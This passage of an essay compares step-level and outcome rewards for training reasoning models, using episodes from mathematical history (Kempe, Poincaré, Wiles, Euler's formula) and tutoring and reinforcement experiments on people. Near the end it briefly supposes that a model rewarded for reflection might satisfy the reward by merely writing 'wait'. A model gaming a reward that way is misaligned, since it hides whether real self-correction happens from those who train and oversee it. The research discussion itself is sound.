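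A progress score might have given Kempe's chains no credit, because nobody in 1879 could have finished the proof that four colors are enough, with or without them. If the goal had been to prove that five colors are enough, the same chains would have been nearly the whole solution.

### The error in Poincaré's prize memoir

Henri Poincaré won a mathematical competition held to mark the 60th birthday of King Oscar II of Sweden and Norway in January 1889. The problem was to find series that describe the motion of any number of bodies attracting one another by gravity. Poincaré admitted that he hadn't fully solved it. He concentrated on a simpler case, in which two heavy bodies circle each other and a third is too light to disturb them.

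Barrow-Green (1993), in *Poincare and the Three Body Problem*, compared the prize-winning version of Poincaré's memoir with the one printed in 1890. In both, Poincaré studies paths that the light body repeats forever. If such a path is unstable, some nearby trajectories move away from it and others approach it, and each family forms a surface. Poincaré examined the curves where these surfaces meet a cross-section. In the prize version, he showed that the two ends of one curve come extremely close together and concluded from a faulty corollary that they meet. The surfaces would then be closed, and the light body would stay within a limited region, where its behavior would be easy to describe.

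In fact the curves cross each other infinitely often. Each crossing belongs to a trajectory that leaves the repeating path, travels far from it and later approaches it again. Barrow-Green calls this arguably the first mathematical description of chaotic motion. *Oscar II's prize competition and the error in Poincaré's memoir* (1994) reports that Poincaré found these crossings only because he had to correct his mistake. The mistake was easy to make. He told the competition's organizer, Gösta Mittag-Leffler, that the distance between the two sides of the surface shrinks faster than any power of the smaller heavy body's mass, so working out more terms of his series would never have revealed the gap.

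In July 1889 Edvard Phragmén, who was editing Poincaré's memoir for publication, told Mittag-Leffler that he found some passages obscure. While dealing with these queries, Poincaré noticed a serious error in a different part of the paper. All three jurors had missed it, and it had not come to light when Poincaré wrote 93 pages of notes answering earlier questions from Mittag-Leffler. Close checking of steps helped, but a grader that scored only the passages Phragmén marked would have penalized the wrong part of the paper.

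The first-error rule would have done more damage here than in Kempe's case, because the faulty corollary comes early, in the second chapter of the first part. In his letter to Mittag-Leffler, Poincaré listed the results he thought would survive, including the existence of periodic and asymptotic solutions, the theory of characteristic exponents (numbers that show whether a repeating path is stable) and a proof that a widely used series diverges. All of these come after the corollary, so the rule would have rejected them. The correctness score Yang and colleagues propose, which judges each result by whether it depends on the mistake, would have kept them.

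A progress score depends heavily on the goal. Barrow-Green finds that the introduction to the prize version is optimistic about solving the general problem, whereas the introduction to the published version stresses negative results. By then Poincaré thought that a full solution would need far more complicated tools than any known. If the goal was to answer the King's question, his estimated chance of success should have fallen when he understood how the light body really moved, and his most important discovery would have received a negative score. The same discovery would have scored very highly with a grader whose goal was a correct account of the motion.

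### Wiles's return to an abandoned approach

Kempe never repaired his proof. Poincaré repaired his within weeks, and Andrew Wiles took about a year, using an approach he had given up and something he had learned from the one that failed.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no nonzero whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Earlier work had shown that it would follow from a statement about equations called elliptic curves. By 1991, Wiles had reduced much of the proof of that statement to finding an upper limit on the size of a Selmer group. He first tried to do this with auxiliary primes, extra prime numbers added to make the problem easier to control. That August he learned of a new construction by Matthias Flach. As Wiles recounts in *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem* (1995), he quickly became convinced that extending it was the more plausible route,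 and he put the auxiliary primes aside.

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Questions from Nicholas Katz and Luc Illusie, who critically read the argument based on Flach's method, led him to discover that it was incomplete and possibly wrong. Richard Taylor joined him in January 1994 to repair it. When they couldn't, they tried an argument using the prime 2, which reached an impasse at the end of August. Taylor still thought the Flach argument might be repairable, so Wiles took one last look at it in September, if only to state exactly why it failed. On September 19 he saw how to complete his earlier approach instead.

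Wiles could now complete his old approach partly because of what he had learned since abandoning it. He had originally used auxiliary primes one less than a multiple of a chosen prime p, such as 5 and 11 when p is 3. In the autumn of 1992, while trying to extend Flach's method, he noticed the importance of some special primes that are one more than a multiple of p, as 7 and 13 are. Ehud de Shalit told him of a useful result about primes of this second kind at the conference where Wiles announced the flawed proof. In a lecture on part of his old approach in early 1994, Wiles "almost unconsciously" used the special primes instead. He later judged this change crucial.

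This is a clear case of a productive dead end. The dead end may not have been necessary, because Wiles might have found the special primes sooner if he had stayed with his first approach. The final proof was also better than the one he had announced. Rubin (1994), in *update on Fermat's Last Theorem*, called the new approach significantly simpler and shorter, though its overall outline was similar.

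A correctness score would have marked down the step that failed and approved the true observations about primes that Wiles made along the way. Its main weakness would have been its silence about which of those observations mattered. A progress score is meant to supply that information, but Wiles's own estimates of his progress were badly wrong for three years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader shared his judgment:

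| Event | Estimated chance of a proof afterwards | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| Before he learns of Flach's method | 0.30 | |
| He switches to Flach's method | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| He believes that the method works | 0.95 | +0.45 |
| The gap appears | 0.30 | −0.65 |
| He changes to the special primes | 0.30 | 0 |
| He completes the old approach | 1.00 | +0.70 |

The crucial change of primes scores zero, because nobody saw its significance at the time. If training credits each step only with its own score, Wiles learns nothing from making it. If training also counts later scores, the change earns 0.70. An outcome reward would also credit the change, but it would give equal credit to the failed attempt with the prime 2, which Wiles doesn't describe as contributing anything.

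### Counterexamples to Euler's formula

Kempe and Wiles were trying to prove true statements, but the statement of Euler's formula for polyhedra itself needed to change. According to the formula, the number of corners minus edges plus faces, V − E + F, is always 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, presents the history as a conversation in an imaginary classroom. The teacher gives a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811:

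1. Cut one face out of a hollow rubber polyhedron and stretch the rest flat. This removes a face, so V − E + F should now be 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total again stays the same. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, as required.

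A pupil objects to step 3. The flattened cube has 8 corners, 17 edges and 10 triangles, so corners minus edges plus triangles equals 1. Removing a triangle from the middle takes away a face but no edge or corner, which lowers the total to 0. The teacher therefore specifies that the triangles must come from the boundary. The pupil then finds an order of removing boundary triangles that also fails, because the eighth triangle takes two edges with it but no corner and leaves two separate triangles. The teacher finally claims only that some suitable order exists.

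Another pupil then attacks the formula itself, not just the proof, with a solid cube that has a smaller cube-shaped hole inside it. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. A picture frame gives 0. One response is to abandon the formula, and another is to redefine "polyhedron" after each counterexample to exclude it, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. The teacher prefers to keep the proof and ask which step the counterexample breaks. Both shapes break step 1, because neither surface can be stretched flat after a face is removed.

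Restricting the formula to shapes that pass this step, those whose surface can be deformed into a sphere, gives a better theorem. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) agrees that this class was worth identifying, but objects to Lakatos's view that mathematicians reach such new concepts by his method of proofs and refutations.

Lakatos invented the conversation, which he describes as "rationally reconstructed" history, so it can't show how often counterexamples lead to better theorems. His footnotes are better evidence. Simon Lhuilier published the hollow cube counterexample in 1812–13, after seeing a mineral collection in which some crystals enclosed others. Many mathematicians still treated Cauchy's proof as beyond doubt, and one said so in print as late as 1890. Lhuilier also repaired one of Euler's proofs with what he called a "trifling observation". Euler had noticed the flaw but gave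 up the proof because he couldn't see how to fix it.

Euler abandoned an approach that needed only a small change, which is the kind of loss that critics of step rewards fear, although no reward was involved. He knew that a step was wrong but not how to repair it, which suggests that telling a solver what to change is more useful than telling it only that a step is wrong.

A correctness score would mark the original step 3 wrong, and under the first-error rule the repaired version would get no credit either. A grader could also give full marks to a monster-barrer who defined polyhedra as the shapes for which V − E + F = 2, because the resulting theorem is true, though trivial. A progress score could not reward either the proof or the counterexamples, because the formula is false for some polyhedra and the chance of proving it for all of them is therefore always zero. An outcome reward with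 the same goal would have the same problem. Using any of these rewards assumes that someone has already asked the right question, which is reasonable for competition problems but less so for research.

### Criticism as feedback and as a reward

In all four histories, revision followed when someone examined particular steps. Heawood tested one case of Kempe's proof, Phragmén questioned obscure passages, Katz and Illusie checked one part of Wiles's argument, and Lhuilier found where Euler's proof failed. Judging the finished work was less useful, since Kempe's false proof enhanced his reputation for 11 years and Poincaré's jury gave him the prize for a flawed paper. This supports the idea that solvers need to know which step is wrong.

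But these critics gave their information to someone who could use it on the same problem, and a reward in training doesn't do that. Suppose a model writes Kempe's proof and a grader finds the double swap. If the model receives this as feedback, it can reread the proof, keep the chains and look for another way to handle five neighbors. Its general habits don't change. If training instead turns the same judgment into a reward of −1, the model can't go back to that proof, and the update changes how likely it is to write similar text on other problems.

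What the model learns then depends on what it treats as similar. It might become more careful about making two changes at once, which would be an improvement. It might also use color chains less often, or avoid proofs that divide into difficult cases. Suppose it had used chains on 40 of every 100 problems and made the double-swap mistake on ten of those 40. An ideal update would remove the ten mistakes and keep the other 30 uses. A crude one might halve both, leaving five mistakes and 15 sound uses. Mistakes become rarer in both cases, so a count of false steps alone would not show that the crude update had also made the model less likely to use a good method.

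A developer could combine feedback with reward by letting a model read a criticism and revise its proof, then rewarding the result to strengthen the model's use of criticism. *R²-Write* did something close to this for writing, by rewarding a reflection only if it led to a useful change in the final text. The histories support this kind of design much more than they support a penalty for each false step.

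Like models, people respond to rewards and penalties. Poincaré paid to print the faulty version, which cost just over 3,500 crowns, about 1,000 more than his prize. The error distressed him greatly, but he went on to write three volumes on the same subject. He could see exactly which inference had failed and how much of his work was sound. A model that receives only a lower score has no such information to limit what it learns from the penalty.

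### Which dead ends history records

These four episodes are famous because something valuable came out of them. Most failed proofs produce nothing useful, and few people write about them. Suppose that mathematicians produce 1,000 failed proofs, of which ten contain an idea that later leads to success. If historians describe eight of those ten and eight of the other 990, half of the failures in the history books will have been productive, compared with 1% of all failures.

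A success rate of 1% could still justify some dead ends in research, where one success may be very valuable. But a grader would struggle to detect a rate that low, since eight continuations from such a step would all fail in about 92% of cases.

Published work also leaves out much of the search behind successful proofs. In *The deductivist versus the heuristic approach* (2015), an appendix to the book version of *Proofs and Refutations*, Lakatos complains that the usual style of presentation "hides the struggle, hides the adventure". A reader sees the final definitions without the counterexamples that made them necessary. These omissions make dead ends look rarer than they are, while the fame of a few productive ones makes dead ends in general look more useful than they are.

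Even Poincaré's error was nearly lost to history. Mittag-Leffler recovered the copies already in circulation, had the edition destroyed and asked Poincaré to keep the details between themselves. The published introduction mentions an error but does not describe it. Barrow-Green could reconstruct it because a copy with Poincaré's corrections survived at the Mittag-Leffler Institute. Similarly, according to BookOfProofs, people writing about Kempe in 1923 treated his mistake as an embarrassment and passed over it.

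The productive dead ends in these histories also took far longer than a reasoning trace and often involved more than one person. Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for eight years, returned to an approach he had dropped three years earlier, and had Taylor, Katz and de Shalit to talk to. Other mathematicians used Kempe's chains in a proof of the four-color theorem 97 years after he published them. A model loses what it learned from a failed attempt when the trace ends, unless software saves it or training builds it into the model.

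That difference weakens the comparison with step rewards, but it doesn't favor outcome rewards. If Kempe's paper were a single trace, it would have counted as a complete failure under an outcome reward based on the proof's validity. Scoring each step might have separated the chains from the mistake. Wiles's case supports outcome rewards only if we count all eight years as one attempt. If we end the attempt in autumn 1993, an outcome reward would have penalized the special primes along with the argument that led him to them.

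## Experiments on people corrected at every step

A computer tutor can point out a student's mistake within seconds, whereas Poincaré and Wiles waited months or years for someone to find theirs. Psychologists have compared students who got instant corrections with students who got them later or not at all, then tested everyone without help. Like the students during the test, a model trained on step rewards usually has to work without its grader.

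### Four versions of a programming tutor

The LISP tutor, built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, taught the programming language LISP by comparing a student's code with known solutions as the student typed. In *The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program*, Corbett and Anderson (1990) gave 55 students one of four versions for the first two lessons, which contained 20 exercises. The standard version interrupted at every error, explained it, deleted it and made the student try again. The flagging version put errors in bold type and let the student fix them, ask for an explanation or carry on. The on-demand version checked the code only when the student asked. The fourth version gave no tutoring. Students in all four groups could run their code to see whether it worked.

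The table gives students' scores on a written test after the lessons, their time per exercise, and how they did the first time they needed each programming rule in the second lesson. The last column is their own rating of difficulty, from 1 to 7.

| Feedback | Test score | Minutes per exercise | Accuracy on first use of a rule | Seconds per correct use | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 55% | 4.6 | 83% | 18.9 | 4.1 |
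| Flagged | 75% | 3.9 | 62% | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| On demand | 75% | 4.5 | 59% | 15.7 | 3.4 |
| None | 70% | 4.5 | 59% | 15.0 | 2.8 |

Neither test scores nor times differed significantly between the groups. Corbett and Anderson conclude that learning depends on the code a student ends up with, not on how the student reached it. But a gap of 20 points is large, and with about 14 students per group, the experiment could have missed a real disadvantage of immediate feedback. The groups also differed in ability, but there was still no significant difference after adjusting for this using scores from later in the course.

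Students with immediate feedback worked more accurately but more slowly. Corbett and Anderson suggest that the students grew cautious because the tutor reacted so strongly to each mistake. Critics of step rewards expect similar caution in models, though the experiment did not show that the students' caution did any harm.

Students with immediate feedback were also better at noticing gaps in their own knowledge, which counts against the critics because learners have to notice gaps before they can repair them. In this group, students who rated the exercises as harder tended to score lower on the test, and the correlation had a magnitude of 0.62. Among students without a tutor, it was only 0.24 and not significant. The students without a tutor were also the most confident that they had learned the material. However, knowing how well one has learned a topic is a broader skill than spotting a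 particular bug, and the written test didn't measure bug-spotting separately.

Students seldom checked their work when checking was optional. Only three of the 11 students in the on-demand group ever asked the tutor to check their code. Students who saw errors in bold fixed 58% of them immediately, although they could have waited.

*Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) describes a longer comparison over five lessons, ending with functions that call themselves. Average scores across two tests were 55% for students given immediate feedback, 55% for those whose errors were flagged, 58% for those given feedback on demand and 43% for those given none. One test took place in an ordinary LISP environment, where students could run and debug their code, and the immediate-feedback group did as well there as the other two tutored groups. That group had also finished the exercises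 in about a third of the time taken by students without feedback. *Locus of feedback control in computer-based tutoring* (Corbett and Anderson, 2001) reports the same pattern for a later programming tutor, with immediate feedback the fastest and equal test results for the three tutored groups.

Students without feedback failed to solve a quarter of the exercises, which Anderson and colleagues think explains their lower scores. Step feedback led the other students to solutions they might never have reached alone. Models trained with outcome rewards have a similar problem when every attempt at a question fails, because the reward then gives them nothing to learn from.

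A wider comparison also favors feedback on steps. In a 2011 review by Kurt VanLehn, cited in the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, tutoring programs that respond to each step raised learning by 0.76 standard deviations over no tutoring, while those that respond only to the answer raised it by 0.31. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with a step-based tutor would outscore about 78% of untutored students, and the average student with an answer-based tutor about 62%. Human tutors raised learning by 0.79, hardly more than the step-based programs. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau*, named after this leveling off, classes both answer-only feedback and reading a textbook as low interaction.

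These figures are the closest human counterpart to comparing step rewards with outcome rewards, and they show that people learned much more with feedback on each step. But a student can learn a lot of physics or programming without getting better at noticing mistakes.

### What happens when the corrections stop

Schooler and Anderson (1990) measured self-correction directly in *The Disruptive Potential of Immediate Feedback*. They taught simplified LISP to people from the university who had never used it. Participants built expressions that rearranged lists, such as one that takes the first item of one list and the last item of another. Some received feedback as soon as they made an error, and others only after completing an expression. On the second day, everyone solved new problems without feedback while the software kept recording their errors, including those they fixed before submitting.

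The first experiment had four groups of seven to nine people, and the second and third had 32 participants each.

| Experiment | Feedback in training | Errors on the second day | Share self-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immediate | 21 | 13% |
| 1 | Delayed | 23 | 17% |
| 2 | Immediate | 45 | 30% |
| 2 | Delayed | 22 | 45% |
| 3 | Immediate | 34 | 14% |
| 3 | Delayed | 18 | 34% |

In the first experiment, immediate feedback shortened training by 40% and did no measurable harm. But the delayed group had hardly practiced self-correction, fixing only 7% of their errors before the tutor intervened. Their feedback arrived automatically as soon as they completed an expression, and the editor made repairs tedious because deleting a function also deleted everything inside it.

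In the second experiment, Schooler and Anderson improved the editor and held back feedback until the participant pressed a key to submit. The delayed group now corrected 37% of its own errors during training. On the second day it made half as many errors as the immediate group and finished in 1,156 seconds, compared with 1,727 for the immediate group. It also corrected 45% of its own errors, compared with 30%, but this difference was not significant. In the third experiment, the delayed group again made about half as many errors, and it corrected significantly more of them itself, 34% compared with 14%.

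Counting only self-corrections would have nearly hidden this difference. In the third experiment, the percentages imply that each person corrected about six of their own errors after delayed feedback and about five after immediate feedback. They left about 12 errors uncorrected after delayed feedback and about 29 after immediate feedback. Counting how often a model writes "wait" in its traces has the same weakness, because it leaves out the errors the model doesn't correct.

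The delayed group may simply have practiced under conditions closer to the test, since they had already learned to edit and submit a whole expression by themselves. Schooler and Anderson therefore looked at the first step of each solution, where skill with the editor should matter least. The delayed group spent longer on these steps (425 seconds in total, against 345) and made fewer errors (4.3 against 6.3), though the difference in errors was not significant. The extra time suggests that they were planning more.

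A recording of one participant, RM, shows how an immediate correction can make a learner lose track of a plan. RM wanted the second item of the list q, a, r, s, and planned to use "tail" to drop the first item, leaving a, r, s, and then "head" to pick out a. RM therefore typed "tail" first. But LISP runs the innermost function first, so the code has to start with "head", and the tutor asked for it. RM complied without knowing why, lost track of the plan and tried a different function. When the tutor asked for "tail", RM typed it and said, "I don't know where the computer is going". RM saw why the expression worked only when it was almost complete, and then solved several similar problems without error.

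Schooler and Anderson offer two explanations. Feedback takes up working memory, so it can push out the plan a person was following. People can also come to depend on feedback and never learn to find errors themselves. An earlier adventure-game experiment by Lewis and Anderson fits the second explanation. Players with immediate feedback were better at choosing the right move, while those with delayed feedback were better at detecting errors.

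These results support the critics more strongly than any result from the larger tutoring studies, but the samples are small and the first experiment found no effect. They also don't show whether feedback must be delayed to teach self-correction. A tutor that gives immediate feedback could perhaps teach it too, if its designers treated finding and fixing errors as part of the task.

### A tutor that allowed reasonable errors

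Santosh Mathan and Kenneth Koedinger built such a tutor for spreadsheets, described in *Fostering the Intelligent Novice* (2005). It taught students to write formulas that still work after copying. Suppose cell B1 holds an hourly wage and column A lists the hours of several workers, starting in A3. The formula A3 × B1 gives the right pay for the first worker. When the student copies it down a row, the spreadsheet shifts both references and computes A4 × B2, which is wrong because the wage is still in B1. The student should have written B$1, because the dollar sign keeps the row fixed.

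One version of the tutor compared students with an expert, who would put in the dollar sign at once, so it flagged the omission immediately. The other compared them with an "intelligent novice", who might forget the dollar sign but would check the copied results, notice the odd numbers and work out the cause. This version let students make the mistake and see its effects. If they tried to move on without fixing it, the tutor coached them through finding and correcting the error.

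Students who used the intelligent-novice tutor did better at solving problems, explaining how references work and applying the idea to new kinds of task, and they kept their advantage on a later test. Mathan and Koedinger conclude that the model of good performance behind the feedback matters more than the timing of the feedback, which earlier debate had focused on. Each tutor stepped in when a student departed from its model, which meant leaving out the dollar sign in the expert model and leaving the wrong numbers on the screen in the novice model.

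The dispute over step rewards is similar. The first-error rule is modelled on a solver who never writes anything false, while the rules that Yang and colleagues propose allow for one who makes mistakes and repairs them. Both kinds of rule can score every step, but they are based on different ideas of what a good solver does on the way to an answer.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from allowing errors, because students in that group also received coaching in finding them. A tutor that allowed the same errors but offered no coaching might have done worse than either version.

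### Rewarding whatever worked before

Tutors give information, and a student may care little about praise or blame from a program. *Reinforcement-Induced Behavioral Stereotypy* (Schwartz, 1982) studied reward more directly, in seven experiments with 115 undergraduates. The students earned rewards by pressing two keys four times each, in any order. There are 70 possible orders, but the students settled into repeating the same sequences.

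When Schwartz instead told students to find the rule that decided which sequences earned a reward, they did not become repetitive. But students who had first spent time only earning rewards were worse at discovering rules, whether or not the rewards continued while they searched.

To see why repetition would hurt, suppose a sequence earns a reward only if it begins with the left key, as 35 of the 70 do. A student who finds one that works can repeat it forever without learning which of its features mattered. By changing the first press, the student may lose one reward but will learn much more about the rule.

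Schwartz's students earned a reward only for a whole successful sequence of presses, although people sometimes cite this research as a warning about rewarding every step. In AI training, that kind of reward is called an outcome reward, so the students' repetition resembles the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found in models trained on final answers.

The harm to rule discovery is also in doubt. Steele, Hayes and Brownstein (1990), in *Reinforcement, stereotypy, and rule discovery*, compared college students who had earned rewards for their key presses, students whose rewards did not depend on what they pressed, and students with no earlier training. All three groups solved the same number of problems in the same number of trials. Both pretrained groups had become equally repetitive, which suggests that doing the same task many times was enough to cause repetition, regardless of what earned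 the reward. The first stage rewarded a particular sequence, while Schwartz's accepted any of the 70, so the experiment was not an exact repeat of his. Even so, it makes the claim that rewards damage later problem solving much weaker.

### Whether a reward can encourage variety

If rewards tend to produce repetition, a designer might try rewarding variety. Schwartz tried this with pigeons and at first concluded that rewarding variety was impossible. To earn food, his birds had to peck two keys four times each, in a different order from the previous trial, and they succeeded on only 36% of trials.

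The obstacle was the requirement of four pecks per key. Eight pecks on two keys can come in 256 orders, and only 70 have four on each key, so a bird that pecked at random would fail almost three times in four. In 1985 Suzanne Page and Allen Neuringer removed that requirement but kept the rule that each sequence must differ from the last. Their pigeons earned food on more than 90% of trials. When food came equally often but no longer depended on variety, the birds varied much less, so rewarding variety had made a difference. Schwartz later accepted that variety could be reinforced.

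His original design had required variety but penalized most of the varied sequences. A reward for models can contain the same conflict if it encourages exploring while a correctness score penalizes the false statements that exploring produces.

It is well established that people, too, can behave variably under reward. Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, cite an experiment by Neuringer in which people learned to spread two responses so evenly and unpredictably that the result passed an extensive set of tests for randomness. They dispute only Neuringer's explanation, that the reward strengthens a general tendency to vary. They think it more likely that individual responses strengthen and weaken in turn. A sequence that has just earned an animal food can't earn it again right away, so it weakens, and sequences the animal has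 neglected earn food instead.

Part of their evidence is that delaying a reward doesn't affect variety the way it affects most rewarded behavior. Behavior usually follows a rule more closely when the reward comes soon after it. In one pigeon experiment, however, about 75% of sequences were varied enough when the keys went dark for two seconds after each peck, which delayed the reward, compared with fewer than 32% when the birds could peck freely.

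The disagreement matters for training because a learner with a general habit of varying its answers might carry that habit to new problems. But one that has only learned that its recent answers no longer earn rewards might stop varying them once repetition is rewarded again. Neither account implies that the variety will be useful. When Schwartz made his students' rewards depend on variety, they developed fixed routines that met the requirement with as little variation as possible. Similarly, a model rewarded for reflection might meet the requirement by just writing "wait".

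### Struggling first and being taught afterwards

Educational researchers have studied a method called productive failure, in which students try to solve problems about a new concept before being taught it. The teacher then explains the concept, often by comparing the students' attempts with the standard solution. In *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur (2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies between this order and the usual one, in which instruction comes first.

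Students who started with problems scored 0.36 standard deviations higher than those who started with instruction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.51. The average student who started with problems would therefore outscore about 64% of those who started with instruction. The advantage ranged from 0.37 to 0.58 standard deviations in studies that closely followed the principles of productive failure. Children in second to fifth grade, however, did better with instruction first.

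Sinha and Kapur also corrected their estimate for unpublished studies, which raised it from 0.36 to 0.87. Such corrections usually lower an estimate, because journals tend to prefer positive results. The increase is therefore a reason for caution, and 0.36 is the safer figure.

Critics who study the limits of working memory argue that beginners waste effort searching for solutions when they know too little to search well. Greg Ashman, Slava Kalyuga and John Sweller tested this in 2020 with fifth-year pupils learning about the energy efficiency of light bulbs. In two experiments, with 64 and 71 pupils, those who received instruction first did better on problems like the ones they had practiced. With more complex material, they also did better on unfamiliar problems. The pupils' age fits the exception that Sinha and Kapur found, so the two sets of results conflict less than the debate suggests.

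Both groups in these studies solve problems and receive full instruction, and only the order differs, so the studies don't test feedback on steps. When the failed attempts help, they help because a teacher then explains what was missing from them. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't include that explanation.

### Following one bad idea to the end

Alan Schoenfeld observed how students fail when nobody steps in and they don't stop to reconsider. *Learning to Think Mathematically* (1992) describes more than 100 videotapes of high school and college students working on unfamiliar problems, usually for about 20 minutes. In roughly 60% of the attempts, the students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and stuck with it whatever happened.

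One pair had to find the triangle with the largest area that fits inside a given circle. They correctly guessed that it has three equal sides, and were still calculating its area when time ran out. When asked how the area would help, they couldn't say. For a circle of radius 1, the area is 3√3/4, or about 1.30, but knowing this doesn't prove that every other triangle is smaller.

Scoring each line for correctness could have given full marks to every accurate line of that calculation. The students needed to notice that they were getting no closer to a proof, and a progress score comes nearer to measuring that. Their session resembles the long traces that Qu and colleagues studied, in which accuracy often stayed flat while the model kept writing.

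Schoenfeld contrasts the students with a mathematician who hadn't worked on geometry for years and remembered less of it than many of them did. The mathematician thought of plenty of approaches that would have failed, but he kept asking whether each one was worth pursuing and dropped those that weren't. He solved a problem that many of the students had failed to solve.

In his own problem-solving course, Schoenfeld walked around the room asking students what they were doing, why they were doing it and how it would help them. By the end of the course, students chose one approach and never reconsidered it in fewer than 20% of attempts. The course also taught them many other things, so the questions may not explain the whole change. But the change suggests that frequent intervention can produce more backtracking, provided that it draws attention to whether the work is making progress. It is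 also evidence against protecting dead ends for their own sake, since most of these students entered them easily but needed help to leave.

### How far the comparison with people holds

The standard LISP tutor's feedback timing is a poor match for step rewards. It erased each mistake before the student could discover it, whereas a model normally finishes its trace, including any mistakes and repairs, before its steps are scored. This timing resembles Schooler and Anderson's delayed feedback, so their results can't show that step rewards leave a model no room to correct itself. Training that cut off each trace at its first mistake would be closer to the LISP tutor. The first-error rule has nearly the same effect because it gives repairs no credit.

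Their working-memory explanation also fits models poorly. RM forgot a plan because the tutor's message displaced it. A model's plan stays in the trace, where the model can refer back to it, and the grader sends no messages while the model is working.

People can also use the information in a correction. In their first experiment, Schooler and Anderson told some participants which function they should have used and told others only that their choice was wrong. During training, the participants who were told the right function made 22 errors that the tutor detected, compared with 35 for the others. A reward in AI training carries less information than either message.

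Models train on far more examples than people do in these experiments. Students in the four-version study completed 20 exercises, and RM needed only one confusing episode to learn how to pick out the second item of a list. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated at least 166,000 solutions during its training. Over that many solutions, a slight but consistent penalty that a student would ignore can change a model's habits. The large number also helps when the reward is good, because chance errors in individual scores tend to average out, but consistent errors, such as marking every repaired mistake as wrong, do not.

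People also have motives besides earning a reward. The students whom Schwartz asked to find the rule never became repetitive despite the reward, perhaps because failed sequences gave them information they wanted. Students grew cautious when a tutor immediately corrected every error, and RM felt stupid after finally seeing the answer. A model can learn similar caution without disliking being wrong, if risky steps earn less reward on average during training. Experiments on students can't show how cautious the model will become, because that depends on how its reward is calculated.
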